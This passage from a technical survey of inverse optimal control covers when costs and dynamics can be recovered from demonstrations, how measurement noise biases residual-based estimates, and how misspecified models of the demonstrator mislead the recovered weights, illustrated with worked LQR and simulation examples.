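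The method was tested on a simulated power system with three state variables and one control. When the estimated gains were exact, the recovered gains were within about 0.000001 of the true ones, compared with an error of 0.74 for an older iterative method. When the estimate was off by 2.5, more than the size of the true gains, the programs that required an exact match had no solution. The relaxed program that used only data still gave an answer, with an error of 1.57. When the estimate was off by 0.5, the same program's reported error was only 0.000017, which is hard to interpret because the wrong estimate is the program's only information about the expert.

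If the second system differs from the expert's, the gains that make it move like the expert's system may not be optimal for any standard cost. Nguyen and Dao give an example of stabilising gains with this problem. Without control, two state variables each halve at every step. The control acts only on the first variable, and the agent responds only to the second. An optimal agent would also respond to the first variable unless it had no effect on future costs, in which case the agent would have no reason to use the control.

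The solution is to add a cross term 2xᵀNᵀu to the cost, where N is another unknown matrix. Every stabilising linear policy is then optimal for some cost. In the simulated power system with altered dynamics, the new controller reproduced the expert's closed-loop motion almost exactly, while the older method did not.

Allowing a cross term makes it harder to understand the agent from the recovered cost. For example, the policy u = −1.5x is optimal for the cost (u + 1.5x)², which just penalises departures from that policy. A perfect fit with a cross term is therefore no evidence that the agent is optimising anything, and the recovered cost may only restate the policy.

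### A mass pushed by a force

Even a standard cost can be ambiguous if there are fewer controls than state variables. Suppose an agent pushes a mass of 1 kilogram along a line towards a target. The state consists of the position x₁, measured from the target, and the speed x₂, so ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. The running cost is

q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + ru².

For any number s, adding 2s·x₁x₂ to this cost is a case of potential shaping and does not change the optimal actions. The added term is the time derivative of s·x₁², so its total over any trajectory that ends at the target is −s·x₁(0)², which does not depend on the agent's actions.

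The gains therefore can't determine all of Q, but they do determine it if the analyst knows that it is diagonal, which means that there is no x₁x₂ term. If the agent uses u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, the Riccati equation gives

q₁/r = k₁²

q₂/r = k₂² − 2k₁.

Gains of 1 and 2 give q₁/r = 1 and q₂/r = 2. If Q need not be diagonal, any off-diagonal entry s between −1.41 and 1.41 also fits these gains when r = 1. Outside that range, Q is not positive semidefinite.

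The second formula also limits which behaviour can be optimal. With gains of 1 and 1, the mass still settles at the target, but q₂/r would be −1. Adding a cross term to the cost does not fix this, because it leaves q₂ unchanged. Under the condition k₂² ≥ 2k₁, an optimal agent starting from rest overshoots the target by at most 4.3 per cent of the initial distance. An analyst who sees a larger overshoot can reject every cost of this kind without estimating any weights.

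Yu and Ni prove that, in tasks without a deadline, this ambiguity arises whenever there are fewer controls (m) than state variables (n). Some nonzero symmetric matrix S then satisfies SB = 0, and adding any multiple of AᵀS + SA to Q leaves the optimal gains unchanged. Even if R is known, (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 numbers in Q remain free. That is 1 for the mass and 28 for a robot arm with 14 state variables and 7 controls.

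Adding control inputs doesn't always remove the ambiguity. If an agent controls two separate scalar systems, its gains determine q/r for each system but not the relative weight it puts on the two systems. Doubling both q and r for one system wouldn't change any of the agent's actions.

### A deadline makes the gains vary

Gains that change as a deadline approaches can reveal unknown dynamics, as with the rule u = −kx earlier, and the cost at the same time.

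With a deadline T and a final cost xᵀHx, the matrix P depends on time and satisfies a differential version of the Riccati equation:

−Ṗ = AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q, with P(T) = H.

If the earlier scalar system with a = b = r = 1 and q = 3 has no final cost, the gain is still close to 3 long before the deadline. It falls to 2.79 one second before the deadline, 1.84 half a second before, and zero at the deadline, when a control could no longer reduce any cost.

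An analyst can recover a, b and the cost ratio q/r from this decline. The state changes at the rate (a − bK)x. One second before the end, K is 2.79 and the factor a − bK is −1.79. At the deadline, K is 0 and the factor is 1, so a = 1 and b = 1. Under the Riccati equation, the gain falls at the rate b·q/r at the deadline. The recorded rate is 3 per second, so with b = 1, q/r = 3.

If the gain had stayed at 3, a = 1 and b = 1 with q/r = 3 would fit, and so would a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 with q/r = 15, because a − 3b is −2 for both.

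In the same example, the optimal agent's gain is 1.5 about 0.4 seconds before the deadline. An analyst who saw only that moment and assumed the task had no deadline would wrongly conclude that no cost fits.

The mass example remains ambiguous if the only change is to add a deadline. Adding 2s·x₁x₂ to the running cost adds s·x₁(T)² plus a constant to the total. Subtracting s·x₁² from the final cost cancels the s·x₁(T)² term, so an analyst who knows neither cost cannot separate the two. Li and colleagues study this case with known dynamics and R fixed as the identity matrix. They give a complete test for whether some pair of running and final costs fits the gains over the whole task, and show that each Q that fits has exactly one matching final cost. Information about the final cost can therefore determine Q.

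### Three conditioning indices

Yu and Ni get this information from their assumption that the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost on the state, H = αQ. In the mass example, this rules out the ambiguity because the change to the running cost is a multiple of x₁x₂ while the change to the final cost is a multiple of x₁². They also require:

- recordings of all states and controls over the whole task, from starting states that span every direction
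- independent effects for the different controls, and dynamics that some feedback rule can stabilise
- a trace of m for R, which sets the scale of the cost

The conditioning indices measure how much information the recordings contain for each of three stages. The states and controls from N recordings form the columns of X(t) and U(t), and the gains K(t) satisfy U(t) = −K(t)X(t). The index c_X is the smallest eigenvalue of X(t)X(t)ᵀ over the whole task. If c_X is positive, the recorded states span the state space at every moment, so least squares determines the gains.

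The second stage separates A from B. Let ΔK(t) be the difference between the gains at time t and their average over the task. The index c_AB is the smallest eigenvalue of ∫ΔK(t)ΔK(t)ᵀdt. With one control, c_AB is positive whenever the gains vary, but with several, the variation must cover every direction in the space of controls. Yu and Ni prove that A and B are unique if and only if c_AB is positive. In the scalar example, c_AB is 1.59 for a 2-second task but only 0.008 for a 0.2-second task, because the gain has little time to change in the shorter task.

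The third index, c_QRH, measures how detectable a change in the cost is from the behaviour. Each change of size 1 in Q and R that respects the assumptions produces a stationarity residual BᵀP − RK over the whole task, and the index is the smallest size this residual can have. If it is zero, some change in the cost does not alter the behaviour.

If c_AB and c_QRH are both positive, exact recordings determine A, B, Q, R and H uniquely. When Q is positive definite, a positive c_QRH is also necessary. For noisy recordings, Yu and Ni smooth the data and estimate the gains and the closed-loop matrix A − BK(t). They then separate A from B with an explicit formula and find Q and R with a semidefinite program. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the errors in the smoothed data and the time steps shrink at suitable rates.

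### How well joint recovery works

The main experiments used simulated chains of two or six masses connected by springs and dampers, with noise of about 3 per cent of the typical signal. Yu and Ni measured the error in the dynamics by adding the relative errors in A and B. For two masses, increasing the number of demonstrations from 30 to 1,000 reduced this error from 4.5 to 1.6 per cent and the error in the cost from 6.4 to 1.6 per cent. For six masses, the error in the dynamics fell from 6.2 to 1.2 per cent and the error in the cost from 11.0 to 2.4 per cent.

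In these tests, the method used more information than the theory requires. It assumed that Q and R were diagonal and fixed the trace of Q at the number of state variables, which was the true value in the two-mass system. The trace of R was also fixed, so the method was given the overall balance between state and control costs. The program also used spline fits and other refinements that the proofs do not cover. In a separate test with noise-free data, the procedure that the proofs do cover became more accurate as the time steps became finer. Its error fell from 3.1 to 0.3 per cent for the dynamics and from 6.4 to 0.6 per cent for the cost.

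Yu and Ni also compared their program with a simpler one that first estimates A and B by regression and then fits a cost. With six masses, 1,200 demonstrations and noise of about 10 per cent, their program had a cost error of 5.4 per cent, against 15.5 per cent for the simpler one. Giving both programs the same assumptions and settings for fitting the cost reduced the simpler program's error to 10.0 per cent, so about half of the original gap came from how the programs fitted the cost. Some of the rest may come from tuning, because the two programs used different time windows to estimate the dynamics.

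A further experiment deliberately removed information. It used a randomly generated system with four state variables, two controls and 3 per cent noise. The last column compares the expert's trajectories with those of a controller designed from the recovered dynamics and cost:

| Data | Error in dynamics | Error in cost | Trajectory mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of 2 seconds | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
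| Task of 0.2 seconds, smaller starting states | 1.94 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Task of 2 seconds, cost fitted to the first 0.09 seconds | 0.066 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the program's version of c_AB fell to the lowest value it allowed, correctly indicating a problem with the dynamics. In the third, only the cost index was low, and the program recovered the dynamics well but not the cost. The indices therefore helped locate the problem. The trajectory mismatch was a poorer guide. It was smaller in the second row even though the dynamics were badly wrong, probably because trajectories have little time to diverge in 0.2 seconds.

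### Agents that replan at every step

Many controllers use receding-horizon control. They plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action, and then make a new plan of the same length from the next state. The end of the plan is always the same number of steps away, so the gains never change, and the information that Yu and Ni use is absent.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies what an analyst can learn from such an agent, assuming that the dynamics and the length of the plans are known. The recovered weights depend on that length. Suppose that x moves to x + u at each step, the cost is qx² + u² at every planned step, and the agent always chooses u = −0.5x. Then q is 1 if the agent plans one step ahead, 0.62 if it plans two steps ahead, and 0.5 if its plans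 have no end.

The cost may also contain linear terms, which can represent a preferred state other than zero. The agent's first action is then always u = Mx + b, where the matrix M and the offset b depend on the weights. M has mn entries and b has m, so the whole policy consists of m(n + 1) numbers. Each observed action supplies m numbers. Recovering p unknown weights from N observations therefore requires both

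p ≤ Nm and p ≤ m(n + 1).

With one state and one control, the policy has only two numbers, so no amount of data can determine three unknown weights. Without linear terms, b is zero and the second limit falls to mn. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For an exact test, Jin and colleagues treat the unobserved later actions of each plan as extra unknowns and solve the resulting polynomial equations to see whether more than one cost fits.

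An analyst can often predict the agent's actions without knowing its weights. Jin and colleagues prove that all objectives that fit the data agree on the action at every point in the affine hull of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is a plane. If two rules of the form Mx + b agree at two points, they agree on the whole line. A new observation on the hull therefore adds no information, so the analyst should look for states outside it. Away from the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance to the hull times the size of the remaining uncertainty in M.

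Recovery and prediction differ most when only the linear terms of the cost are unknown. One exact observation then determines b, and therefore the agent's action in every state. But if the linear weights on states and controls are all unknown, no number of observations can recover them, because there are n + m weights and b has only m entries.

These guarantees apply only while the agent keeps planning the same number of steps ahead. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of changing this number on a system with one control and two state variables, position and speed. The agent planned 10 steps ahead, and the analyst had eight state-action pairs and knew everything except the matrix Q. Q has three unknown entries, but the policy has only two numbers, so Q was not identifiable. Without noise, two pairs whose states point in different directions would have given as much information as all eight.

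They then predicted the actions of an agent that planned only 4 or 2 steps ahead, in 1,000 new states. The table shows the average errors:

| Method | 4 steps, exact data | 2 steps, exact data | 4 steps, 5% noise | 2 steps, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old policy | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| Infer Q, assuming one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Infer Q, assuming replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

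Inferring a cost worked much better than copying the policy, because the analyst could solve the forward problem again for the shorter plans. Modelling the replanning correctly halved the error with exact data but made little difference with noisy data. For the shortest plans, the wrong model did slightly better, but this is weak evidence because the experiment used only one system and one short recording.

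The correct model still made errors with exact data because several matrices Q fit the actions of an agent planning 10 steps ahead. The system is a discrete-time version of the mass pushed by a force, so the part of Q that the data don't determine is probably close to the 2s·x₁x₂ term. That term adds about s times the squared final position to the cost of a plan. This is almost zero for a 10-step plan, which ends near the target, but a 2-step plan can end far from it, and then the term affects the agent's actions.

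## How measurement noise biases the recovered weights

Demonstrations recorded by cameras, motion sensors or people contain small random errors. When a residual method treats these records as exact, the errors can bias the recovered weights, and more data does not remove the bias.

### Why the recovered weight is too small

Suppose that an agent starts at x, chooses a control u and ends at y = x + u. It minimises wy² + u², so its choice satisfies

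wy + u = 0.

An analyst has no record of x, knows u exactly and measures y with a random error e. The error averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of y. For a trial weight v, the residual is v(y + e) + u. Since u = −wy, this equals (v − w)y + ve, and its average square is

(v − w)²E[y²] + v²σ²,

where E[y²] is the average of y². The first term is smallest when v is the true weight, but the second is smallest when v is zero. Least squares settles between the two, at

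v = w · E[y²]/(E[y²] + σ²).

If E[y²] and σ² are both 1, the recovered weight is half the true one. The estimator is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the true weight as the number of observations grows. It converges to the wrong value, so more data only makes the analyst more confident in that value. The analyst can't detect the error from the size of the residual, because the residual is smaller at the recovered weight than at the true one. For w = 1, its average square is 0.5 at the recovered weight and 1 at the true weight.

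With a single feature, noise a tenth of the typical size of y makes the weight only 1 per cent too small. The bias can be much larger when two features rise and fall together. Suppose that w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + u = 0, both true weights are 1, and y₁ and y₂ have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If only y₁ has noise, with a variance of 0.1, least squares converges to w₁ = 0.66 and w₂ = 1.31. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent cares twice as much about the second feature as about the first.

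### Noise that the weights do not multiply

The bias arises because the unknown weight multiplies the measurement error. If the analyst measures y exactly and u with noise e of variance σ², the residual is (v − w)y + e, where the weight does not multiply the error. The average squared residual is (v − w)²E[y²] + σ², which is smallest at the true weight, so noise in u alone causes no bias.

Changing the normalisation can also remove the bias. If y is the noisy quantity, the analyst can fix its weight at 1 and estimate the weight on u instead. The error in y is then multiplied by a known constant, and the estimate converges to the correct value, 1/w.

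Fixing either weight gives a biased ratio if both measurements are noisy. With w = 1 and all variances equal to 1, fixing the control weight gives a ratio of 0.5, and fixing the other weight gives 2. If there is only one unknown ratio and the errors are independent, the true ratio lies between the two estimates. The analyst can therefore fit the data both ways to see how far noise may have biased the ratio, without knowing the noise variance.

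The errors are often not independent. An analyst who knows x but has only a noisy measurement of u would calculate y as x + u, which puts the same error into both terms. With w = 1 and both variances equal to 1, the estimate then converges to zero. The same bias occurs if the record is exact but the agent carries out its plan imperfectly. A bilevel method avoids this bias here because it compares the recorded control with the predicted control, −wx/(1 + w), and the noise enters only additively.

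Additive noise in the residual must also average zero, or it biases the recovered weights. In the 10-metre driving example, the residual contains the square of the final braking. If the braking measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5, their squares are too large by 0.25 on average, and the estimated ratio w₁/w₂ rises from 1.76 to 1.79. Squaring a noisy quantity also causes the bias in Bellman residuals that use a single sampled next state.

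### The inconsistency theorem

In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) distinguish two kinds of consistency. An estimator is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters, and risk consistent if its prediction error converges to the lowest the model allows. Risk consistency is still defined when the model is wrong and has no true parameters.

They prove that the KKT residual method of Keshavarz and colleagues is, in general, neither. The same is true of a method by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Ioannis Paschalidis, whose residual comes from a variational inequality. That residual is the largest improvement, estimated from the slope of the objective, from moving to any other permitted decision.

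The proof is a counterexample. An agent chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + p)x, where the analyst knows p but not θ, whose true value is 10. Without the limits, the agent would choose (θ + p)/2. Since p is 0 or 20 with equal chance, the agent chooses 5 when p is 0 and 10 when p is 20, because the upper limit rules out 15. Each measurement is off by +1 or −1, so the analyst sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often. As the number of measurements grows, the KKT estimate of θ converges to 6.59 and the variational-inequality estimate to 9.84.

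The observations of 4 and 6 do not bias the estimate. Their noise enters the stationarity residual, 2x − θ − p, only additively, and on their own they would give θ = 10. The bias comes from the observations near the limit. When p = 20, every θ from 0 to 10 leads to a choice of 10, so these observations contain no information about θ within that range. But a recorded 9 appears to lie below the limit. The stationarity residual is then λ − (2 + θ) and the slackness residual is −λ, so no multiplier λ makes both zero. The smallest possible total squared residual is (2 + θ)²/2, which the method can reduce by lowering θ.

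Matching predicted decisions to recorded ones avoids this problem. The prediction for p = 20 is 10 whatever θ is, so those observations add a constant to the error and don't affect the estimate. Aswani and colleagues explain that the problem arises in general because residual methods measure how far a decision falls short of the best objective value and how far it breaks the constraints, whereas noise shifts the decision itself.

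Residual methods can still work on some problems despite the theorem. In this example, the KKT estimate would be consistent if none of the decisions were near a limit.

### Linear and quadratic examples

Aswani and colleagues compared the methods in two simulations with one unknown parameter and a noise standard deviation of 1. In the linear example, the agent minimises (θ + p)x with x between −1 and 1, and θ is 1. In the quadratic example, it minimises x² − (θ + p)x with x between 0 and 1, and θ is 0.5. The table shows the average error in θ over 100 repetitions:

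| Example | Observations | KKT residual | Variational inequality | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.829 | 0.498 | 0.093 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 0.817 | 0.478 | 0.0009 |
| Quadratic | 30 | 0.228 | 0.705 | 0.248 |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.296 | 0.006 |

In the linear example, the KKT error stayed near 0.82 however much data there was. A linear objective has its minimum at a limit, so the problem described above affected every decision. In the quadratic example, about three quarters of the decisions lay between the limits, where the noise is additive, and the KKT error kept falling as data increased. With 30 observations, the KKT method was slightly better than matching decisions, so its inconsistency matters most when data are plentiful.

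The researchers also tested the methods on a real thermostat in a university building. The model assumes that people trade comfort against energy use when they choose a temperature, and that they prefer a higher temperature when it is warmer outside. After training on 1,000 settings, the matching method had a mean squared error of 1.31 squared degrees Fahrenheit on new data, compared with 2.22 for the KKT method. Even with only 10 training settings, the matching method's error was 1.37. The noise may not explain the whole difference, since the simple model is unlikely to describe the occupants exactly.

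Matching decisions is harder to compute. Aswani and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses an objective in which unknown parameters multiply each other, so it does not show that the problem is this hard for every weighted sum of features. Their enumeration algorithm is practical for at most four or five parameters, since a grid with 100 values for each of five parameters already has ten billion points.

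People may also settle for a nearly optimal decision, in which case the model predicts a set of acceptable decisions instead of a single one. In *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, Aswani (2017) estimates the parameters together with how far the agent falls short of the optimum. He proves that earlier methods for this problem are inconsistent when the data are noisy and that his own is consistent under mild conditions.

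### Noise in recorded movements

Recordings of movement are especially vulnerable to noise because many costs depend on acceleration or jerk, which the analyst has to calculate from positions. If a sensor measures a joint angle every 0.01 seconds with an error of 0.1 degrees, an acceleration calculated from three neighbouring angles has an error of about 2,400 degrees per second squared. A smooth 90-degree movement lasting 1.2 seconds has a peak acceleration of only about 360 degrees per second squared.

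Bečanović and colleagues report that in 2022 Colombel, Daney and Charpillet found large errors in both the weights and the predicted trajectories at this noise level. The tests used a simulated planar arm with two joints. Bečanović and colleagues conclude that the plain residual method should not be used on human movement. They add that most papers using the method never solved the forward problem with the recovered weights to check whether those weights reproduced the recorded movement.

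### Averaging out the noise first

The simplest remedy is to reduce the noise before calculating any residuals. If the analyst in the first example averages 60 measurements of each y, the noise variance falls from 1 to 1/60, and the recovered weight rises from 50 to 98 per cent of its true value. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues averaged 60 noisy recordings of a simulated walk, which helped their method in the same way.

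Because repeated measurements of the same decision are not always available, Aswani and colleagues replace each recorded decision with a weighted average of decisions made in similar situations, then choose the parameters for which the averaged decisions are closest to optimal. In the counterexample, averaging turns 4 and 6 into 5, and 9 and 11 into 10. These averages equal the agent's true choices, so the residual is zero at the correct value, θ = 10.

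If the objective is linear in the parameters, the second step is a convex problem, so the method can handle many more parameters than enumeration can. In a simulation with 100 unknown weights and 1,000 observations, its total error was 2.7, compared with 17.8 for the KKT method. However, averaging needs enough data. In a different simulation with ten weights and ten observations, its error was 2.46, slightly higher than the KKT method's 2.26.

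The method is consistent if the objective is strictly convex, extreme errors are rare and the data cover every kind of situation. With one variable describing the situation, the proven bound on the error in the averaged decisions shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/18), where n is the sample size, so halving the bound would take about 262,000 times as much data. The simulations suggest the bound is very loose.

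### Estimating the trajectory and the weights together

The analyst can use a single-level method instead of averaging first. This method estimates the true trajectory and the weights together, with the optimality conditions as constraints.

In the opening example, such a method finds corrected values of y and u that satisfy wy + u = 0. If both measurements have noise of variance 1, its estimate converges to the true weight. But this depends on knowing the relative size of the errors. If only y is noisy and the method penalizes deviations in y and u equally, it estimates a true weight of 1 as 0.62.

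Bečanović and colleagues tested a single-level method on their simulated arm, using one recording at a time and noise levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees in each joint. The error in the trajectory grew in proportion to the noise. Only a few noise levels led to large errors in the weights, and those errors came from the features that rise and fall together.

The single-level method was about 15 times as fast as the bilevel one, but much of the gain probably comes from its use of derivatives of the trajectory with respect to the weights. The bilevel method searched without derivatives. Bečanović and colleagues note that a bilevel method could calculate them too, so the 15-fold speedup is not a general measure of the advantage of a single-level search.

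In 2023, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet proposed a different way to correct the trajectory. Weights that satisfy the optimality conditions exist only if the matrix of those conditions loses rank, so their method finds the trajectory closest to the recording that makes the matrix lose rank, then applies the ordinary KKT method to that trajectory. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the rank condition is slow to compute, and the method has to describe the movement with low-degree polynomials to keep the search manageable.

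### Maximum likelihood

If the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, maximum likelihood chooses the weights whose predicted trajectory has the smallest squared distance from the measured one. If the variances differ, more precise measurements count for more.

Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, compare two likelihood methods with the KKT residual. One assumes the starting state is known exactly, while the other also estimates it. For linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, they prove that the second method's expected likelihood is highest at the true weights. The expected KKT residual is generally not lowest at those weights. Among multiples of the true weights, it is lowest at zero, because smaller weights also reduce the effect of the noise on the residual.

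Limits on the controls make the likelihood harder to maximise, because one cannot tell from the noisy record which limits the agent had reached. If each of ten controls can be free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit, there are 59,049 combinations. Menner and Zeilinger first fit the data as if the agent had reached no limit. For each limit, they then calculate the highest likelihood possible if the agent had reached it. They discard the limit if that likelihood is no higher than that of the fit they already have, and examine the remaining combinations, starting with the most promising.

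The simulations used a linear system and a nonlinear one, with 1,000 trials at each noise level, and measured how well the recovered weights predicted the controls. The KKT method's errors grew fastest as the noise increased. Estimating the starting state helped even when its measurement was fairly accurate. On the linear system, the median computation times were 0.15 seconds for the KKT method, 1.19 seconds for the simpler likelihood method and 3.07 seconds for the likelihood method that also estimates the starting state.

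### Errors in variables

Statisticians call regression with noisy explanatory variables an errors-in-variables problem. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) shows that the stationarity condition has this form. The recorded controls enter the matrix that multiplies the weights and multipliers, so noise in the controls becomes noise in the matrix.

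Two proposed methods estimate the optimal controls, the weights and the size of the noise. If the analyst knows the type of noise, such as Gaussian, the first method uses random sampling to estimate its variance and supply starting values, then uses a solver to find the most probable controls and weights. If the type of noise is unknown, the second method, based on total least squares, alternates between estimating the variance and finding the controls that satisfy the optimality conditions and are closest to the recordings.

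Both are consistent for linear systems with quadratic features and linear constraints if the noise has zero mean and the solver finds the global optimum. The theory also assumes that all demonstrations are noisy copies of the same optimal control sequence. This assumption fits a person who repeats one task from the same starting point, but not a collection of different trips.

In a simulated spring-damper system with true weights of 10, 5 and 7, the errors-in-variables method had an average weight error of 0.57 when the noise was 5 per cent of the typical control, compared with 2.38 for the KKT method. At 20 per cent noise, the errors rose to 1.05 and 2.89. For a simple vehicle model, the KKT error stayed at about 3.2 from 5 to 20 per cent noise, while the errors-in-variables error rose from 0.29 to 0.98. In a model of blood glucose, the solver needed very careful tuning to reach a usable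 answer, which could be a serious obstacle in practice.

### Limits that look inactive

When an agent is at a limit, a noisy measurement will almost never fall exactly on that limit. Suppose the driver who wants to go at 90 km/h faces a limit of 30, and the true weight on speed is 5, so without the limit the driver would choose 75 km/h. If a sensor records 29.4 km/h instead of 30, strict complementary slackness sets the multiplier to zero. The method then fits the weight as if the driver had chosen this speed freely, and returns 0.49, less than a tenth of the true weight.

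One simple correction treats any recorded violation of a limit as a decision exactly at the limit. If a driver is travelling at a 30 km/h limit, this corrects a sensor reading of 30.6 km/h but not one of 29.4. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) instead replaces each limit with a penalty for exceeding it. With exact data and a large enough penalty, this replacement does not change the recovered weights.

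Averaging the penalty over the possible errors in noisy data turns its sudden start at the limit into a gradual one. The slope of the penalty is half its full value when the average recorded value is exactly at the limit, and 16 per cent of its full value when the average is one standard deviation inside the limit. The size of the noise determines how gradually the penalty starts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose this by hand.

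They tested the three approaches on simulated systems, with ten demonstrations per trial and ten trials. The table shows the average error in the weights:

| System | Noise | Plain KKT | Simple correction | Gradual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-damper | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Spring-damper | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
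| Vehicle | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Vehicle | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

The true weights for the pendulum were 10, 5 and 7. The plain method's error of 8.60 equals √(5² + 7²), so the method probably set the last two weights to zero. The simple correction helped slightly on the spring-damper system and hardly at all on the pendulum.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradual penalty, because the new method also averages the stationarity equations over the demonstrations before squaring them, while the plain method squares them separately for each demonstration. Averaging first cancels much of the noise when the demonstrations are noisy copies of one trajectory. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* states that its least-squares estimate remains biased in general. This estimate is easier to compute than a joint estimate of the trajectory and the weights,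 but it has not been proved consistent.

### How far noise can move the estimate

Even an unbiased estimator can be inaccurate if the behaviour hardly depends on the weights. In the 10-metre driving example, the weight ratio is 1800/T⁵, so a 1 per cent error in the recorded duration changes the ratio by about 5 per cent.

Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, give a general test of this sensitivity for methods that match trajectories. They consider linear systems with convex features and upper and lower limits on the controls. Their test calculates how the predicted trajectory changes when each weight changes slightly. If every combination of small changes in the weights alters the trajectory, no other weights near the true ones produce the same behaviour. The test requires the trajectory to change smoothly with the weights, but it may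 not do so where a control is just reaching a limit.

They also prove an error bound that does not need this smoothness. Suppose that moving the weights a distance d from their true values raises the squared mismatch with noise-free data by at least a constant times d². Then, if the total size of the noise, δ, is small enough, any estimate close enough to the true weights has an error of at most Cδ. The constant C is large when the mismatch grows slowly, as when two features have nearly the same effect on the trajectory. The bound covers the worst possible errors, so it does not show that the estimate improves with more data, and it does not apply to residual methods.

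The test has to use the quantities that the sensors record. If they record only the states, the test cannot distinguish two sets of weights that lead to the same states but different controls.

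## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Better sensors reduce noise, but they don't help if the analyst has the wrong model of the agent. Statisticians call this problem misspecification. It takes three forms here:

- The list of features omits something the agent cares about.
- The planning assumptions are wrong, such as the discount factor, how far ahead the agent plans or how randomly it chooses.
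- The agent is not optimising anything.

Suppose that, in the two-step plan, the analyst overlooks that the agent cares about x₁ and fits the cost wx₂² + u₀² + u₁². For the exact demonstration, u₀ = −0.6 and u₁ = −0.2, the residuals are 0.2w − 0.6 and 0.2w − 0.2. Least squares gives w = 2 instead of 1 because the remaining feature absorbs part of the missing one's effect. The squared residuals still sum to 0.08, which indicates that something is wrong. A wrong feature can also leave no sign, as when an observer explains the driver's four-second manoeuvre by jerk instead of acceleration.

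An agent that optimises nothing can also fit the model perfectly. Suppose an agent in the two-state world rolls a ten-sided die at every step and goes to B unless it rolls a 1 or a 2. Under the soft Bellman equation, a higher reward for B than for A fits this behaviour exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that such a reward is well defined even when the model is wrong, but is not necessarily the agent's own.

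### A wrong discount factor

The soft-optimal agent heads for B 80 per cent of the time, and its reward depends only on the state. Its reward gap r(B) − r(A) is therefore ln 4 divided by the discount factor, or 1.54 with the true discount factor of 0.9. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers a gap of 2.77 and still reproduces the 80 per cent exactly.

The error appears when the world changes. Suppose the agent's next choice of room becomes final. All its future rewards then depend on that choice, and the log-odds of choosing B rise to γ(r(B) − r(A))/(1 − γ), which equals ln 4/(1 − γ). The analyst predicts odds of 4², or 16 to 1, in favour of B, so he expects the agent to choose A about 6 per cent of the time. The real agent's odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Correcting the discount factor later doesn't help if the analyst keeps the old reward. With a reward gap of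 2.77 and a discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts that the agent heads for B 92 per cent of the time in the original world.

People's discount factors are hard to establish, and published estimates vary widely. A single factor may not be the right model either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, that is, more steeply over the near future than over the distant future.

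A wrong assumption about the amount of randomness does less harm, because it only rescales the recovered rewards, which still rank all policies correctly. The error matters when the analyst compares the reward with something measured separately, such as a price.

### Small residuals and wrong trajectories

Users of residual methods hope that the weights with the smallest residual also reproduce the recorded behaviour. Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Optimal Control Methods*, examined whether this holds for the minimum-principle method of Johnson and colleagues and its extension to several agents. They call a residual trustworthy if the weights that minimise it are approximately those that minimise the trajectory error. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and recorded values, after each variable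 is divided by its largest recorded value.

They give three necessary conditions for a trustworthy residual:

1. The optimality conditions are both necessary and sufficient.
2. The analyst knows the features that allow the smallest possible trajectory error.
3. The method excludes the all-zero answer.

In their single-agent example, a force pushes a mass for six seconds, and the true cost is u² + 2x₁² + x₂². With all three features, the residual and the trajectory error were both smallest at the true weights. Moderate noise moved the two minima only slightly apart. When the researchers left out the position feature x₁², the minima were far apart, and the trajectories produced by the two sets of weights did not follow similar trends.

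This example shows that a missing feature can make the residual misleading, but not that it always does. In the two-step plan without x₁, minimizing the residual gives the best available weight, since a least-squares fit to the two controls also gives w = 2. Johnson and colleagues' test with an extra cost term also gave fairly good trajectories. Karg and colleagues held the initial costate, which the method normally estimates, at its true value, so the example does not show exactly what the method would have returned.

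Karg and colleagues' results for games are more worrying. In a differential game, several agents act on one system and each minimises its own cost. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. They simulated two robots that cross paths without colliding, and gave the method noise-free data and the right features. The residual was only 0.0000001, but the trajectory error was about 2,800, even though an error near zero was possible.

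This happened because the method had converted the final cost for missing the target into a running cost and dropped the condition on the final costate. The residual therefore no longer depended on the weight of the final cost. Requiring a large weight on reaching the target raised the residual to 0.0028 but reduced the trajectory error to 12.6, which the researchers regard as a perfect match.

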